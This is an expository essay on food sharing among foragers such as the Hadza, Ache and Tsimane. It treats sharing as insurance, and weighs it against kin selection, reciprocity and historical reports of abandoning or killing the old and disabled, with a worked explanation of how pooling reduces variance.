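# Food Sharing as Insurance among Foragers, and Support for People Who Cannot Repay

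## Foragers, sharing and the kinds of need

Foragers are people who live mainly by hunting, gathering or fishing. In most of the forager societies that anthropologists have described, people share food well beyond their own households. They share large game most widely, and a successful hunter's family may keep only a modest part of his kill. Many anthropologists and economists have explained this custom as insurance. Hunters often come home with nothing, but they rarely all fail on the same day, and meat does not keep. A family that shares its surplus, and eats from others' kills when its own hunters fail, therefore gets a steadier diet than a family that eats alone. Pooling means combining what several people obtained and dividing it, so that each person's share varies less from day to day.

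Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, a hunter who kills a kudu, a large antelope, cannot carry it home by himself. In allAfrica's *Hunter-Gatherer Societies Are Often Put On a Pedestal As Paragons of Equality* (2026), the anthropologists Duncan Stibbard Hawkes and Christopher von Rueden describe how he covers the carcass with dry grass to hide it from hyenas and goes back for help. People from the camp come out, cut up the animal, carry it home and divide it again. Every family gets some, and the meat is shared again once it is cooked. The hunter's household keeps half on a good day, and sometimes much less. People may walk in from other camps for a share.

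Insurance easily explains part of this sharing, since a man who eats from another hunter's kudu today may bring in a kill of his own next week. But the meat also goes to people who will never hunt. Many of them can give something else back, as Hadza women do when they gather fruit and other plants. A camp may include an adult who cannot get any food because of a lasting disability, and people who feed that adult cannot be doing it in the hope of getting meat back next week.

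### The peoples who recur

Much of the measured evidence comes from a few peoples, including the Hadza of Tanzania. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, which draws on fieldwork from 2016 and 2017, estimates that about 1,000 Hadza remain there and that about 300 of them still live as hunter-gatherers. Their camps hold roughly 30 adults, and the membership changes a good deal during the year.

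The Ache of eastern Paraguay hunted and gathered full time, over some 20,000 square kilometres, until outsiders made contact in the mid-1970s. They now live in permanent settlements and grow food, but still spend up to a third of their time on long foraging trips. *It's a Wonderful Life* (Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues, 2000) reports on food distributions in one settlement of 117 people, where the median adult gave away 87% of what they produced.

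When anthropologists measured food sharing among the Hiwi of Venezuela, 106 Hiwi lived in a permanent settlement and still got 95% of their diet from wild foods, according to Michael Gurven's *To give and to give not* (2004).

The Yora, the Shiwiar and the Tsimane are forager-horticulturalists, people who hunt, gather and fish but also grow food. The Yora of Peru divide game equally among families on forest trips. In the village, a family keeps about 40% of its game and gives the rest to about three of the ten other families. The anthropologist Lawrence Sugiyama recorded how often illness and injury kept the Shiwiar of Ecuador's Amazon forest from getting food.

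The Tsimane of lowland Bolivia are far more numerous, at about 17,000 according to the census figure in *Female reproductive status and ecological conditions impact the magnitude of sex differences*, a paper on immunity. They grow plantains, manioc, rice and corn, and they also hunt, fish and gather fruit. Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues (2012) report in *From the womb to the tomb* that closely related families often live in clusters that produce and eat together.

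### How much the evidence can bear

Gurven's 2004 review covered the 45 forager and forager-horticulturalist groups for which he could find an explicit account of food transfers. About half were in South America or Africa. Most of the accounts are verbal descriptions without weighed portions. Only eight groups, four of them South American, had a numerical estimate of contingency, the degree to which what one gives a person depends on what that person gave before. Only two groups, the Hiwi and the Ache, had a published detailed analysis that compared the importance of several causes of sharing. Fieldworkers have since added to the list, but Gurven and Jaeggi (2015), in *Food Sharing*, still described observational studies as limited in number.

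None of these peoples lives in isolation. The Ache settlement in the 2000 study stood on the edge of a reservation that Protestant missionaries administered for another people, the Guarani. Hadza trade on a small scale with neighbouring herders, and governments and missions have tried more than once to settle them. Settlement changes how people share food. Gurven reports that kinship and past giving had little effect on which Ache families received meat on forest treks, but strong effects at the reservation. Figures from a settled village are therefore a poor guide to how the same people shared twenty years earlier, and a worse guide to how people shared in prehistory.

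The samples are also small and cover short periods. The Ache forest data in Gurven's comparison come from four two-week treks, with 17 to 48 people on each. Two weeks is long enough to record a hunter's bad luck, but not to show whether a gift is repaid ten years later. Lasting disability is even harder to study, because a settlement of a hundred people may include only one adult who can never get food, or none. Most of what anthropologists know about such people comes from anecdotes.

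Anecdotes depend on who tells them. In *The Mountain People* (1972), Colin Turnbull wrote that the Ik, a people of northern Uganda who combined foraging with gardening, abandoned children and mistreated the weak and elderly. Anthropology News ranks the book among the most controversial ethnographies and rejects the simple picture of a people made selfish by scarcity. Favorable accounts need the same caution, because people often tell a visitor the rule and then do something else. Among the Gunwinggu of northern Australia, Gurven notes, the explicit rules for dividing large kangaroos and wallabies matched how people divided only about half of the animals.

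### Transient need, chronic need and old age

Gurven lists four causes of food shortage (ability, knowledge, luck and the number of dependants) and sees no reason to expect the same pattern of sharing for all of them. For the insurance explanation, the cause matters less than whether the shortage will end. Transient need is a shortage that people expect to end, such as one caused by a run of bad luck or a healing injury. Chronic need is one that they do not expect to end, such as one caused by lasting disability or frailty.

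Transient need can last a long time. Tsimane produce less than they eat until their late teens, and a couple with several children typically runs a food deficit until the parents are about 40. Such a family may rely on food from others for twenty years, then give food to others once the children can feed themselves. A man with an incurable injury may need far less food over the same years, but his need is chronic. People who feed an injured man don't always know which kind of need he has, because a broken leg may mend well, badly or not at all.

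Old age falls between the two. The decline will not reverse, so the need is chronic in that respect, but it comes on slowly, and the old person has usually spent decades feeding others. Tsimane food production peaks in the mid-forties and on average still exceeds consumption into the seventies, though Gurven and Stieglitz's team sampled only 22 people over 70 and could not distinguish their surplus from zero. Older people may also receive food for reasons that have little to do with need. Stibbard Hawkes and von Rueden point out in allAfrica that the Hadza reserve certain cuts of meat for older men. In several other groups, younger hunters hand game over to older men, who may then favour themselves when they divide it.

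### Two ways in which giving can pay

Evolutionary biologists have two standard explanations of costly help. Kin selection is the evolution of help to relatives, who share the helper's genes. Food that raises the survival and fertility of close relatives works as an indirect form of reproduction, in the phrase that *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers* applies to help between generations. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition in 1964. Helping pays when

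rB > C,

where C is the cost to the giver and B the benefit to the recipient, both counted in survival and fertility, and r is their relatedness: one half for a parent and child, a quarter for a grandparent and grandchild, an eighth for first cousins. Food for a child must therefore do the child more than twice the good it would have done the giver, and food for a cousin more than eight times. Eight times is less extravagant than it sounds. A hunter with a whole kudu gives up very little with his twentieth kilogram, and the cousin may have eaten nothing since yesterday.

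*The Food Sharing Debate* quotes Natasha Chuprina of Ust Avam, Siberia, who said in 2001 that her family did not skimp when a woman asked them for meat, because she was a relative and a single mother. Nobody in the woman's household hunted or fished, so she could hardly repay meat with meat. Her children, who were also the family's kin, stood to gain a great deal from the meat.

Even so, a gift to a relative does not by itself establish kin selection. Most neighbours in small communities are related to some degree, so almost any division of food will favour kin. Relatives may also make good exchange partners. Hiwi relatives tended to live near each other, and Gurven found that distance between houses predicted giving better than kinship did. When he wrote, no study of human food sharing had measured B and C in survival and births.

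Reciprocal altruism is giving something up to help someone because that person is likely to help in return later. The two need not be related, but the return, allowing for delay and the chance that it never comes, must be worth more to the giver than the food is now. This condition is easiest to meet when the giver is full and the recipient is hungry. One of the Mamaindê of Brazil, for example, told the anthropologist Paul Aspelin that "if one doesn't give, one doesn't get in return", and that most distributions left out certain people who rarely or never gave anything.

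The return does not have to be equal or the same kind of food. Kuikuru villagers in Brazil give manioc to people without a manioc field in exchange for help with weeding. The best Tsimane hunters seem to do less garden work and to exchange part of their kills for garden produce. These exchanges do not smooth out the supply of meat, as Gurven observes, but they allow more people to repay. Someone who cannot hunt may still be able to weed, mind children or mend tools.

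The cases therefore differ in what the giver can expect to gain later from feeding the recipient. A healthy hunter who missed today will probably have meat to share soon. A hunter with a fever can share meat later, if he recovers and stays in the group. An old hunter may have little meat to offer, though he may have advice or other help. An adult with a severe lasting disability may have nothing to give in return. Feeding that adult can still benefit the giver in other ways, for instance if onlookers prefer generous partners or if the recipient is kin, but then insurance between the two of them no longer explains the sharing.

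Whether sharing works as insurance depends on what givers can expect, even though some will get back less than they gave. A householder whose house never burns down has still bought protection with the premiums. Gurven and Jaeggi apply the same reasoning to productive hunters, some of whom may give food all their lives and never receive any in return. Givers may also receive food from people other than those they fed. Young hunters who feed the old under a general rule cannot expect much from those old people, but others will feed them under the same rule when they are old. Gurven compares this to state pensions.

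### Origins, persistence and motives

Writers on food sharing often fail to distinguish why a practice arose, why it persists and what givers feel, though the answers can differ for the same gift. Gurven and Allen-Arave's team argued that Ache who share more than usual earn a reputation for generosity, which brings them more help when they fall ill. They also noted that sharing for some other reason probably had to exist first, since nobody can stand out as generous where nobody shares. Reputation could therefore sustain and extend sharing without having started it.

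Food sharing may persist for several reasons, and its benefits are not enough to show which explanation is right. Sharing evens out a group's food supply whether people give in order to be repaid, to help relatives or to show off their skill. It also does so under tolerated theft, where owners let others take food because it is not worth the trouble of defending. Gurven therefore argues that showing a group benefits from sharing does little to explain why its members share. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) list risk pooling as one of several processes that keep foragers relatively equal, along with giving on demand, building a good reputation and moving away.

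Repayment alone does not easily explain meat sharing among the Hadza. *Hunting and nuclear families* reports that little of the meat from large prey went to the hunter's own household. Neither a man's success nor the hours he spent hunting affected how much meat his family got from other men's kills. On those data, a Hadza man who stopped hunting big game would have received as much meat from others as before, so the prospect of a larger share does not explain why he keeps hunting.

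What givers feel is a question for psychology, and the answer settles less about the other two than one might hope. Many people say they share because it is the custom, or because others would otherwise be angry and think them stingy. When Kirk Endicott asked the Batek, foragers of the Malay Peninsula, why they did not expel a lazy man who took more than he contributed, they answered that he was a Batek. None of these people mentioned getting meat in return later. But natural selection can favour a feeling because it benefits the person who has it, even if that person never works out the benefit. Gurven and Jaeggi add that friends may give and receive in rough balance for years and disapprove of anyone who keeps count.

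An experiment among the Hadza tested how much people would take from others, as the anthropologist Kristopher Smith described in Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026). Each player sat in private with their own photograph and a face-down photograph of an unnamed camp mate. One photograph had eight tokens on it and the other had four, and the player could move tokens either way before exchanging them for dried banana chips. Most players took everything the other person had, though a few gave tokens away even when they had started with fewer. Equal splits were much more common when the other person had started with more, because players were willing to take from someone richer. The game deliberately removed reputation and any prospect of repayment, whereas hunters bring a kudu into camp in front of everyone. People can evidently share meat widely and still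 strongly prefer, in private, to have more for themselves.

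## Early records of support, neglect and killing of the old and disabled

Before the late 1970s, anthropologists rarely weighed the food that foragers shared. They described who gave to whom and classified the gifts. Marshall Sahlins drew up the best-known scheme in a 1965 essay, reprinted in *Stone Age Economics* (1972). He placed exchanges along a line with generalized reciprocity at one end, where the giver sets no time, amount or form for a return and keeps giving even if none comes. Balanced reciprocity, in the middle, is the prompt exchange of things of about equal worth. Negative reciprocity, at the other end, is the attempt to get something for nothing by haggling, cheating or theft. Sahlins argued that people move along this line as kinship grows more distant, giving freely at home, trading evenly with others of their tribe, and trying to get the better of strangers.

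The scheme describes life in a forager camp fairly well, but it doesn't explain why people give. Sahlins's practical sign of generalized reciprocity was a flow of goods that runs one way for a long time. A hunter who feeds an unlucky neighbour and a daughter who feeds her blind mother therefore both count as generalized reciprocity, although the neighbour will probably repay in meat and the mother never will. Someone who asks for no return may still expect one, may be helping kin, or may dread being called stingy. Sahlins thought that sharing would shrink back to the household in a severe famine, but that claim is about how much food the givers have. It leaves open whether they stop feeding a person who has become permanently helpless.

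### What ethnographers wrote about the old

Evidence on that question came from scholars who searched older ethnographies for remarks about the aged. Leo Simmons of Yale published the first large survey, *The Role of the Aged in Primitive Society*, in 1945. He compared 71 peoples, including foragers, herders and farmers, on 109 traits, from diet and property to funerals. In 1962 he restated his findings in *Aging in Primitive Societies* and was blunter about the causes. He saw no evidence that people look after their parents by instinct, as parents may look after their children, and concluded that each generation had to learn to do it.

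Simmons found many examples of support. Among the Polar Inuit (his "Polar Eskimo"), old couples, the infirm and people he called cripples went to the cliffs every summer to help store the winter's bird meat, and women too feeble to travel mended clothes indoors. Many peoples also reserved certain foods for the old by forbidding them to everyone else. *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly* (Baker and Jacobsen, 2024) collects several examples. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari held that ostrich eggs were too dangerous for younger people, and the Chukchi of Siberia thought reindeer milk harmful to the young. Simmons suspected that the old manipulated such rules for their own benefit. Whatever the motive, the rules entitled old people to food they did not have to repay.

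The economists Baker and Jacobsen also turned Simmons's data into indices and correlated them. Societies treated old people better where the old did more directly productive work (a correlation of 0.38) and where they gave more knowledge and advice (0.43). Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between societies. Baker and Jacobsen concede that the sample is small and has many gaps. Their index of good treatment combines respect, distinction and family support, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone fed a particular old person. The correlation could also run the other way, since people who are well fed and well regarded can go on working longer.

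Simmons judged neglect or abandonment of the old to be fairly frequent. Peoples on the move often left a helpless old man or woman with water, some food, fuel and a lighted fire. Simmons also found reports that custom imposed a violent death on some old people in nearly a third of the 71 peoples. One such report came from E. W. Hawkes, who wrote in 1916 that the Inuit of Labrador treated old people with great respect and also killed those for whom life had become a burden, usually at their own wish. Relatives regarded the killing as proof of devotion. But Simmons found reports of a distinct honour attached to such deaths for only about half of the groups that killed the old.

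According to Simmons, many old people urged their relatives to leave them behind, explaining that they had done the same to their own parents. This complicates Gurven's comparison of food for the old with a state pension. A rule of leaving the old behind can pass down the generations as easily as a rule of feeding them. Each generation avoids the burden of supporting its parents and later goes without help from its children, so nobody is cheated. The pension argument shows how a custom of support could last once a group has it, but not why some groups have it and others do not.

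Simmons concluded that the old were safer where the young also gained from looking after them. This is close to the theory of reciprocal altruism, which biologists formulated later.

### The able old and the decrepit

Around 1980 Anthony Glascock and Susan Feinman coded a worldwide sample of non-industrial societies for how people treated the aged. Jay Sokolovsky reports in *Status of Older People* that people killed some of the old in about one-fifth of the societies, and that 84% of the societies showed some form of nonsupportive treatment, a broad category that includes treatment much less severe than killing. He does not give the number of societies these shares are based on, so they are best read as rough proportions.

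Glascock found that few societies had a single way of treating the old. Supportive and death-hastening behaviour commonly existed in the same society, so the 84% does not mean that nearly everyone treated all old people badly. People distinguished between old men and women who could still manage for themselves and the decrepit, who struggled with the most basic tasks. Those they neglected, abandoned or killed were mostly the decrepit.

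The distinction between the old and the very old makes sense of Hawkes's report from Labrador. Sokolovsky writes that people in tribal societies usually begin to count as old in their forties or thereabouts, when their work or social role changes and long before most of them are frail. Many peoples recognise a separate category for the very old whose abilities have sharply declined. Simmons found it called "overaged", the "useless stage" and the "sleeping period", and thought that every people recognised such a stage and differed only over when it began. One ethnographer could therefore truthfully report that a people honours its elders and another that the same people kills them, because they were describing people at different stages of old age.

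The percentages also count societies, so they reveal little about how many old people were abandoned or killed. A society that had left one old man behind in a bad winter, in the grandparents' generation, could be counted alongside one that regularly killed the frail. Few people may have lived long enough to be at risk. Simmons estimated that no more than three or four per cent of people in the earliest societies reached 50, though he had little demographic evidence for that. He added that almost nobody lived long once helpless, because illness, cold or hunger soon killed them.

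Several scholars have tried to derive a general rule from this pattern. Pamela Amoss and Stevan Harrell proposed in 1981 that old people's standing depends on how far their contributions exceed the support they need, and on how much they control things that younger people want. Under this rule, decrepit people have low standing unless they own something. This fits Simmons's remark that even relatives gave more weight to requests from old people with property than to requests from poor ones. Foragers mostly have little property. According to Sokolovsky, nobody had tested the whole proposal on a large sample of societies. He also notes that some kinds of power put old people at risk, especially a reputation for transforming things by magic, which could lead to an accusation of witchcraft.

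### The Ache before contact

The surveys relied on brief remarks in other people's books, but Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado interviewed Ache who had lived in the forest before contact. In *Ache Life History* (1996) they quote a man who told them that he used to kill old women, including his own aunts. His account is first-hand and probably not meant to flatter his people, but it does not show how often such killings happened. It also seems at odds with Simmons's finding that old women tended to gain more respect among gatherers, hunters and fishers than in other kinds of society. Ache men of 50 or 60 could still be powerful. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ache*, two or three of them organised most of the rituals and club fights (formal duels with heavy clubs) in the twenty years before contact.

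According to the entry, about one in ten Ache children born died by infanticide or child homicide. Parents killed children whom the entry calls defective, as well as twins and babies born too soon after a sibling. When a man died, people unrelated to his children often killed them soon afterwards. Ache also sacrificed girls to accompany important older men to the grave. In Hill and Hurtado's tabulation of deaths in the forest, infanticide was the most common cause of death among unweaned infants. The one-in-ten rate is an average over all children born, so the risk to a disabled child or an orphan must have been higher, perhaps far higher.

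These same bands shared meat more completely than almost any other people on record, pooling it and dividing it equally, and they taught children from a very young age to give away part of any food they received. This evidently did not guarantee everyone a place in the band, and *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* suggests that the sharing and the killing may be connected. Ache men and women both attended births, and people other than the parents had a say in whether a baby lived. If everyone eats from the same kill, each additional child leaves less for the rest of the band, so elders have a reason to limit the number of children and to choose which ones survive. The argument is a thought experiment, without data on which elders decided what. But the killing of fatherless children by people who were not their kin is at least what one would expect if neighbours resented feeding them.

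Hamilton's rule for help to kin can explain the killing of both orphans and disabled babies. An unrelated man has no genetic stake in an orphan. Parents have a large one in a disabled baby, but feeding and caring for the baby may add little to its chances of surviving and having children, and may take a good deal away from an older sibling. The rule explains these killings too easily, though, because nobody had measured the losses and benefits in advance. If the Ache had raised their disabled children, the same rule could have explained that by a larger benefit.

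Support for the orphans is harder to explain as insurance. A healthy orphan needs help only temporarily, because he will one day hunt or she will gather and raise children. But the return is fifteen or twenty years away, and whoever fed the child might not be there to collect it, since Ache bands changed their membership several times a year.

Ache figures are a poor guide to foragers in general. Paraguayan peasants and Guaraní neighbours killed Ache on sight until the middle of the twentieth century, and captured their children to sell as slaves. Epidemics after contact killed about half of the Northern Ache, so those who described forest life to Hill and Hurtado were survivors recalling the past. In a 2007 comparison that John Hawks quotes in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers*, Hill and colleagues found no single pattern of mortality typical of all foragers. Young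 Hiwi adults, for example, died at about twice the rate of young Ache and Hadza adults, and violence was as important a cause of their deaths as disease.

### Hearsay and witnessed acts

Stories of killing the old spread easily. In 1918 T. R. Georgevitch described a custom called *lapot* in the highlands of eastern Serbia, in which families killed aged parents with an axe or a stick and invited the village to watch. Despite its detail, the account is probably a legend, and Georgevitch himself suggested that it grew out of tales about Roman soldiers. The anthropologist Robert Maxwell cites the belief that the Inuit commonly abandoned their old and sick, but adds that the practice may have been less widespread than people think. Details also change in retelling. Maxwell places the Siriono, another people known for abandoning the infirm, in the highlands of Bolivia, but they lived in the lowland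 forest.

Allan Holmberg, who lived with the Siriono in the early 1940s, was present when a band moved camp and left behind a woman who was too ill to walk. Her husband told him that she was going to die anyway, and Holmberg later came upon her remains. She was middle-aged, so the band left her because of illness rather than old age. This setting was also abnormal, because epidemics had killed most of the Siriono within living memory.

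Reports of kindness need the same scrutiny. Hawkes wrote that the Inuit of Labrador usually killed the old at their own request, but he presumably heard this from the living. Harriet Rosenberg found the opposite distortion among the Ju/'hoansi. Old people complained loudly and constantly that nobody looked after them, while relatives and neighbours were bringing them food and water. Complaining was a way of making others keep up their help. A visitor's account would have depended on whom they asked, since the old described neglect and the young would have described devotion.

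Some long-term support is as well documented as the abandonment Holmberg described. Richard Lee, who worked among the Ju/'hoansi in the 1960s, reported in 1968 that children and grandchildren fed old people long after they had stopped producing food. At one waterhole all four elders were partly or wholly blind. Lee knew these people and saw them take part in decisions and healing rituals. He also reported that the Ju/'hoansi valued the blind, the senile and the crippled for their ritual and technical skills, so it is hard to say they gave nothing back.

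### Carrying and feeding

One foraging people fed its blind elders, while another left a sick woman in her hammock. Simmons attributed such differences mainly to movement and hardship. People who followed game had no home where the old could stay, so the old travelled with them until they could go no further. He thought abandonment began in dire necessity and that ritual kept the custom alive after the necessity had passed. In some societies, he reported, relatives wanted to end the practice before the old were willing to give it up, because the old regarded it as their right.

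Sahlins made the point about movement more exactly in *Stone Age Economics*. He accepted that hunters killed infants and old people because they could not support them, as long as "support" meant carrying them, not feeding them. Those killed were people who could not move by themselves and would slow the camp down. The Ache fit this well because they moved camp almost every day, while the Ju/'hoansi could stay beside a permanent waterhole for months in the dry season. A blind man in a Ju/'hoansi camp like that would need food and someone to lead him about, but in an Ache band he would have needed a guide through dense forest nearly every day.

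If Sahlins is right that bands abandoned the old because they had to keep moving, the abandonment is weaker evidence about food sharing than it appears. People who left a lame woman behind might willingly have fed her for years if they had lived in a village, and feeding her may have been the smallest part of the burden. Mobility can't be the only reason for abandonment and killing, though. A six-year-old orphan can walk, but the Ache killed some orphans. Fatherless children lacked a protector, however often the camp moved.

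The role of scarcity is harder to judge, because the early writers seldom recorded how much food a group had when it left someone behind. Simmons inferred from harsh climates and nomadic life that groups did this out of necessity. Glascock found that the same society often supported some old people and hastened the death of others. General poverty cannot fully explain this difference, since all of them lived with the same climate and game. Bad seasons may have determined when a group stopped supporting someone, but they do not explain why the decrepit came first.

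Any theory of sharing therefore has to allow for support that is common and often generous, but that often stops when a person's dependence becomes permanent. Insurance explains why support stops better than why it is given. If people feed a sick hunter because he will hunt again, they lose that reason once it is clear that he won't, and this roughly predicts how Glascock's societies treated the decrepit. Insurance has more trouble explaining why others went on feeding people like Lee's blind elders. Perhaps the elders' knowledge and healing were enough in return, or perhaps their children would have fed them anyway. The early records rarely include how much food such people received, who gave it, or what happened to those who had no children and no special skill, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

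## 1980 to 1990: food sharing measured as protection against bad hunting luck

The early records lacked measurements of who gave food to whom. Such measurements began among the Ache in the early 1980s. Hillard Kaplan, Kim Hill and two colleagues joined nine foraging trips between October 1981 and May 1982 and spent 81 days in the forest. The Ache had given up full-time foraging four to ten years earlier, so these trips were excursions from settled life. But the parties, which averaged about 25 people, lived almost entirely on wild food for a week or two at a time. They finished the food they had brought within a day or two and took home less than 1% of the calories they obtained.

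### Who ate whose food

In *Food Sharing among Ache Hunter-Gatherers of Eastern Paraguay* (1984), Kaplan, Hill and colleagues recorded "consumption events" because nobody could weigh every portion while two dozen people were eating. Each event identified the eater, the food and the person who had obtained it. The team collected these records in four ways. An observer followed one randomly chosen adult for a whole day, noted every ten minutes what everyone in sight was doing, or recorded everyone who ate from a single item of food. At morning and evening meals, each observer recorded all the eating in one part of the camp. This produced about 5,500 entries.

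Counting how often people ate would be misleading if they took bigger portions from their relatives' kills. The team checked this for women, whose portions were about 120 grams when their husbands had killed the animal and 140 grams when another man had. The difference could easily have been due to chance, though only 13 of the portions came from husbands' kills.

Ache men got 89% of the meat they ate from people other than themselves, their wives, parents, children and siblings. For women and children the figure was about 85%. A hunter's wife ate from his kills no more often than she would have if the camp had divided the meat at random. His children ate from them slightly more often, which the team attributed to chance because it had run so many tests. The hunter himself ate from his own kills less than half as often as he would have if the meat had been divided at random. Ache men believed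 that a hunter who ate his own game would lose his ability to hunt.

These figures describe where each person's food came from. In *From Forest to Reservation*, Gurven, Hill and Kaplan (2002) used the four trips with the most systematic records to calculate how much of the food a family acquired went to other families. Families gave away 89% of their meat, 87% of their honey, 73% of palm hearts, 70% of palm starch and fruit, and 59% of insect larvae. With about seven families on a trip, equal division would have sent 85% of everything to other families, so a hunter's family kept slightly less than an equal share of his meat.

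If people share to protect themselves against bad luck, they should share unpredictable foods most. Meat and honey fit this prediction, but plant foods fit it less well. Gathering is steadier than hunting, yet the Ache gave away most of what they gathered. A family kept about 1,500 to 2,000 calories from a find of plant food, honey or larvae, even when the find held 20,000. Gurven and colleagues concluded that people often collected such food intending to give it away. At the Arroyo Bandera settlement in 1998, families also gave away 78% of their crops, which protection against a failed hunt cannot directly explain because they could harvest crops whenever they needed them.

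### Five explanations of Ache sharing

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (1985), in *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers*, compared five explanations for sharing: kin selection, tolerated theft, reciprocity over time, cooperation in getting the food, and conservation of resources. For meat and honey, the foods that the Ache shared most, the data fitted the predictions of tolerated theft and reciprocity, with some qualifications. They fitted kin selection poorly because close relatives got no extra meat.

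Tolerated theft and reciprocity are hard to separate because both predict wide sharing of large foods that different people obtain on different days. Winterhalder (1997), in *Gifts given, gifts taken*, gives Kaplan and Hill's reasons for doubting tolerated theft. The Ache often saved food for people who were absent when the camp divided it and so could not have demanded a share. Men who looked better able to defend meat did not seem to keep more of it. Hunters also ended up with less than other people, though under tolerated theft a hungry neighbour would have no reason to keep demanding meat once both had equal amounts.

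Winterhalder did not think this ruled out tolerated theft, which the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones had proposed mainly to explain how sharing began. People might have started by taking food from each other and later come to give it for other reasons. If so, the behaviour of the Ache in 1982 is weak evidence of how sharing began.

Kaplan and Hill also estimated that sharing meat alone improved people's nutritional status by 40%, sharing honey alone by 20%, and sharing everything by 80%. Sharing adds no food, so the gain comes entirely from who eats and when. But without sharing, families would presumably hunt less and gather more, and the gain compared with that more cautious way of life would be smaller.

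### The arithmetic of pooling

The benefit of pooling depends on how many people pool and on how far their luck coincides. Suppose that n hunters each have a daily catch with variance s², a measure of how widely the catch swings around its average. Let r be the correlation between any two hunters' catches. At r = 0 one man's luck has no bearing on another's, and at r = 1 they always do well or badly together. The variance of the total catch is then ns² plus n(n − 1)rs², where the second term comes from hunters having good and bad days at the same time. Dividing the catch equally among the n hunters divides the variance by n², so the variance of one share is

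s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

When n hunters pool their catches and share them equally, the variance of each share is s²/n if their luck is independent, where s² is the variance of a single hunter's catch. If their luck coincides perfectly, the variance stays at s², so pooling does not reduce it. The average share is the same in both cases.

A hunter with a 40% chance of success each day gets nothing on 60% of days. If their luck is independent, five such hunters all fail on 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of days. Gurven and Jaeggi do the same calculation for six hunters and get 4.7%. The table gives the variance of a share as a percentage of the variance a lone hunter faces.

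| Hunters pooling | Variance left, r = 0 | Variance left, r = 0.3 | Days when all fail (40% success, independent luck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 8% |
| 8 | 13% | 39% | 2% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% | under 0.01% |

The last column makes pooling look somewhat safer than it is. On another 26% of days, exactly one of the five hunters succeeds, and his animal has to feed everyone. A peccary (a wild pig) provides plenty of meat for that, but an armadillo doesn't provide much.

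Hunters' luck is also unlikely to be fully independent. Ache men cooperated in taking about 60% of their game. When a party meets a herd of peccaries, several men may kill on the same day, and when the party finds no tracks they may all fail, which pushes r above zero. Cooperation can also lower r, since a man who leaves his own search to help corner a monkey may go home without a kill because another man succeeded.

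### Why a small group is enough

Winterhalder (1986), in *Diet choice, risk, and food sharing in a stochastic environment*, first simulated a forager who did not share food, met prey at random, and chose which kinds to pursue. He looked for the choice that made the forager least likely to fall below a starvation threshold. Choosing prey carefully helped surprisingly little. In one simulation, even the safest diet left the forager below the threshold in 10% of foraging periods. The safest diet was usually the same as the diet that brought in the most food, or only a little broader.

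He then studied sharing by adapting a model that the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had used to study why English farmers scattered their strips of land across open fields. A farmer with strips in several places combines good and bad luck across different soils, much as a camp does across different hunters. The model uses the same three quantities as the formula above: a lone forager's variance, the number of people who pool, and the correlation between their catches. Sharing worked very well under a wide range of conditions and failed only when foragers strongly tended to succeed or fail at the same time. Groups of six to eight producers got most of the benefit.

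The formula shows why the number is so small. However large the group, pooling cannot remove the variance that comes from shared luck, rs². It can remove only the rest, s²(1 − r), and a group of n removes a fraction 1 − 1/n of that. Six hunters therefore remove 83% of the removable variance and eight remove 88%, whatever the correlation. Going from eight to sixteen adds only another 6 percentage points, and sixteen families are harder to keep track of than eight.

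Ache behaviour at Arroyo Bandera roughly fits this pattern. A family there could have given food to any of 23 others, but over four months it gave about three quarters of its output to only three of them, according to Gurven, Hill and Jakugi (2004), in *Why Do Foragers Share and Sharers Forage?* The match is suggestive but weak evidence, because houses stood about 100 metres apart and most of the food came from gardens, so families may have shared with only a few others for convenience.

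A forager could also even out his own supply by saving. Statistically, spreading the catch of seven trips over time evens out one man's supply as much as pooling one day's catch does for seven men. Winterhalder notes that the saver still has runs of lean days before he builds up a store, that he has to preserve the food, that some of it spoils, and that hungry neighbours will ask for it. He expects saving mainly where everyone has a surplus at the same time, as with the salmon and acorns of some Native American peoples. There, r is close to 1, and neighbours have nothing to offer each other on a bad day.

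Sharing only surplus food can protect households better than pooling everything. In 1989 Michelle Hegmon simulated harvests among the Hopi, maize farmers of Arizona whose fields lay in several different zones. Only 46% of households survived 20 years if they never shared, compared with 73% if all households combined their harvests and divided them equally, and 92% if each household met its own needs first and gave only from its surplus. Under full pooling, a few disastrous harvests could leave households that had just enough with less than they needed. The Hopi had granaries, so the figures do not carry over to a forest camp, but the principle probably does. The Ache, who gave away nearly all their meat, relied on there being more food the next day.

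### How often hunters fail

All of these calculations depend on a hunting success rate, and published rates for the same people can differ widely. Gurven and colleagues estimate that an Ache hunter kills nothing on about 40% of days, and so succeeds on about 60%. Gurven and Jaeggi give a range of 35–60% for hunters in the American tropics generally. But Hiwi men, who also live there, got meat on only 24% of the days they foraged. Those days may include some when a man mainly fished or dug roots, which would lower his measured success rate even if he hunted just as well.

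The Hadza figure is far lower because it covers only big game and leaves out small animals, honey and everything that women gather. Hadza men who go after big game make a kill on 3.4% of individual hunts, which is presumably the source of the 4% of excursions that Gurven and Jaeggi report. Agta men in the Philippines succeed on 21% of hunting days, and men of the !Kung, the larger population to which the Ju/'hoansi belong, on 27%. Among the Efe of the Congo forest, the rate for individual hunts runs from 11 to 30%. A hunt may last an hour or a day, so rates per hunt and rates per day are not directly comparable. The rates also depend on whether a man who helped run down an animal that another man killed is counted as successful.

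How much pooling can do depends on which success rate is used. A Hadza camp of thirty adults might have fifteen hunters. If each hunts once a day with a 3.4% chance of a big kill, the camp gets no big animal on about 60% of days. By the formula, pooling among fifteen hunters still removes 93% of the variance that pooling could remove, but the variance is so large to begin with that the supply remains extremely uneven. A kudu feeds a camp for more than a day, and the Hadza eat many other foods, so nobody need starve. But sharing large game does not give them a steady daily supply of meat, and Winterhalder's six to eight producers would be far too few to provide one.

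### Weeks without meat

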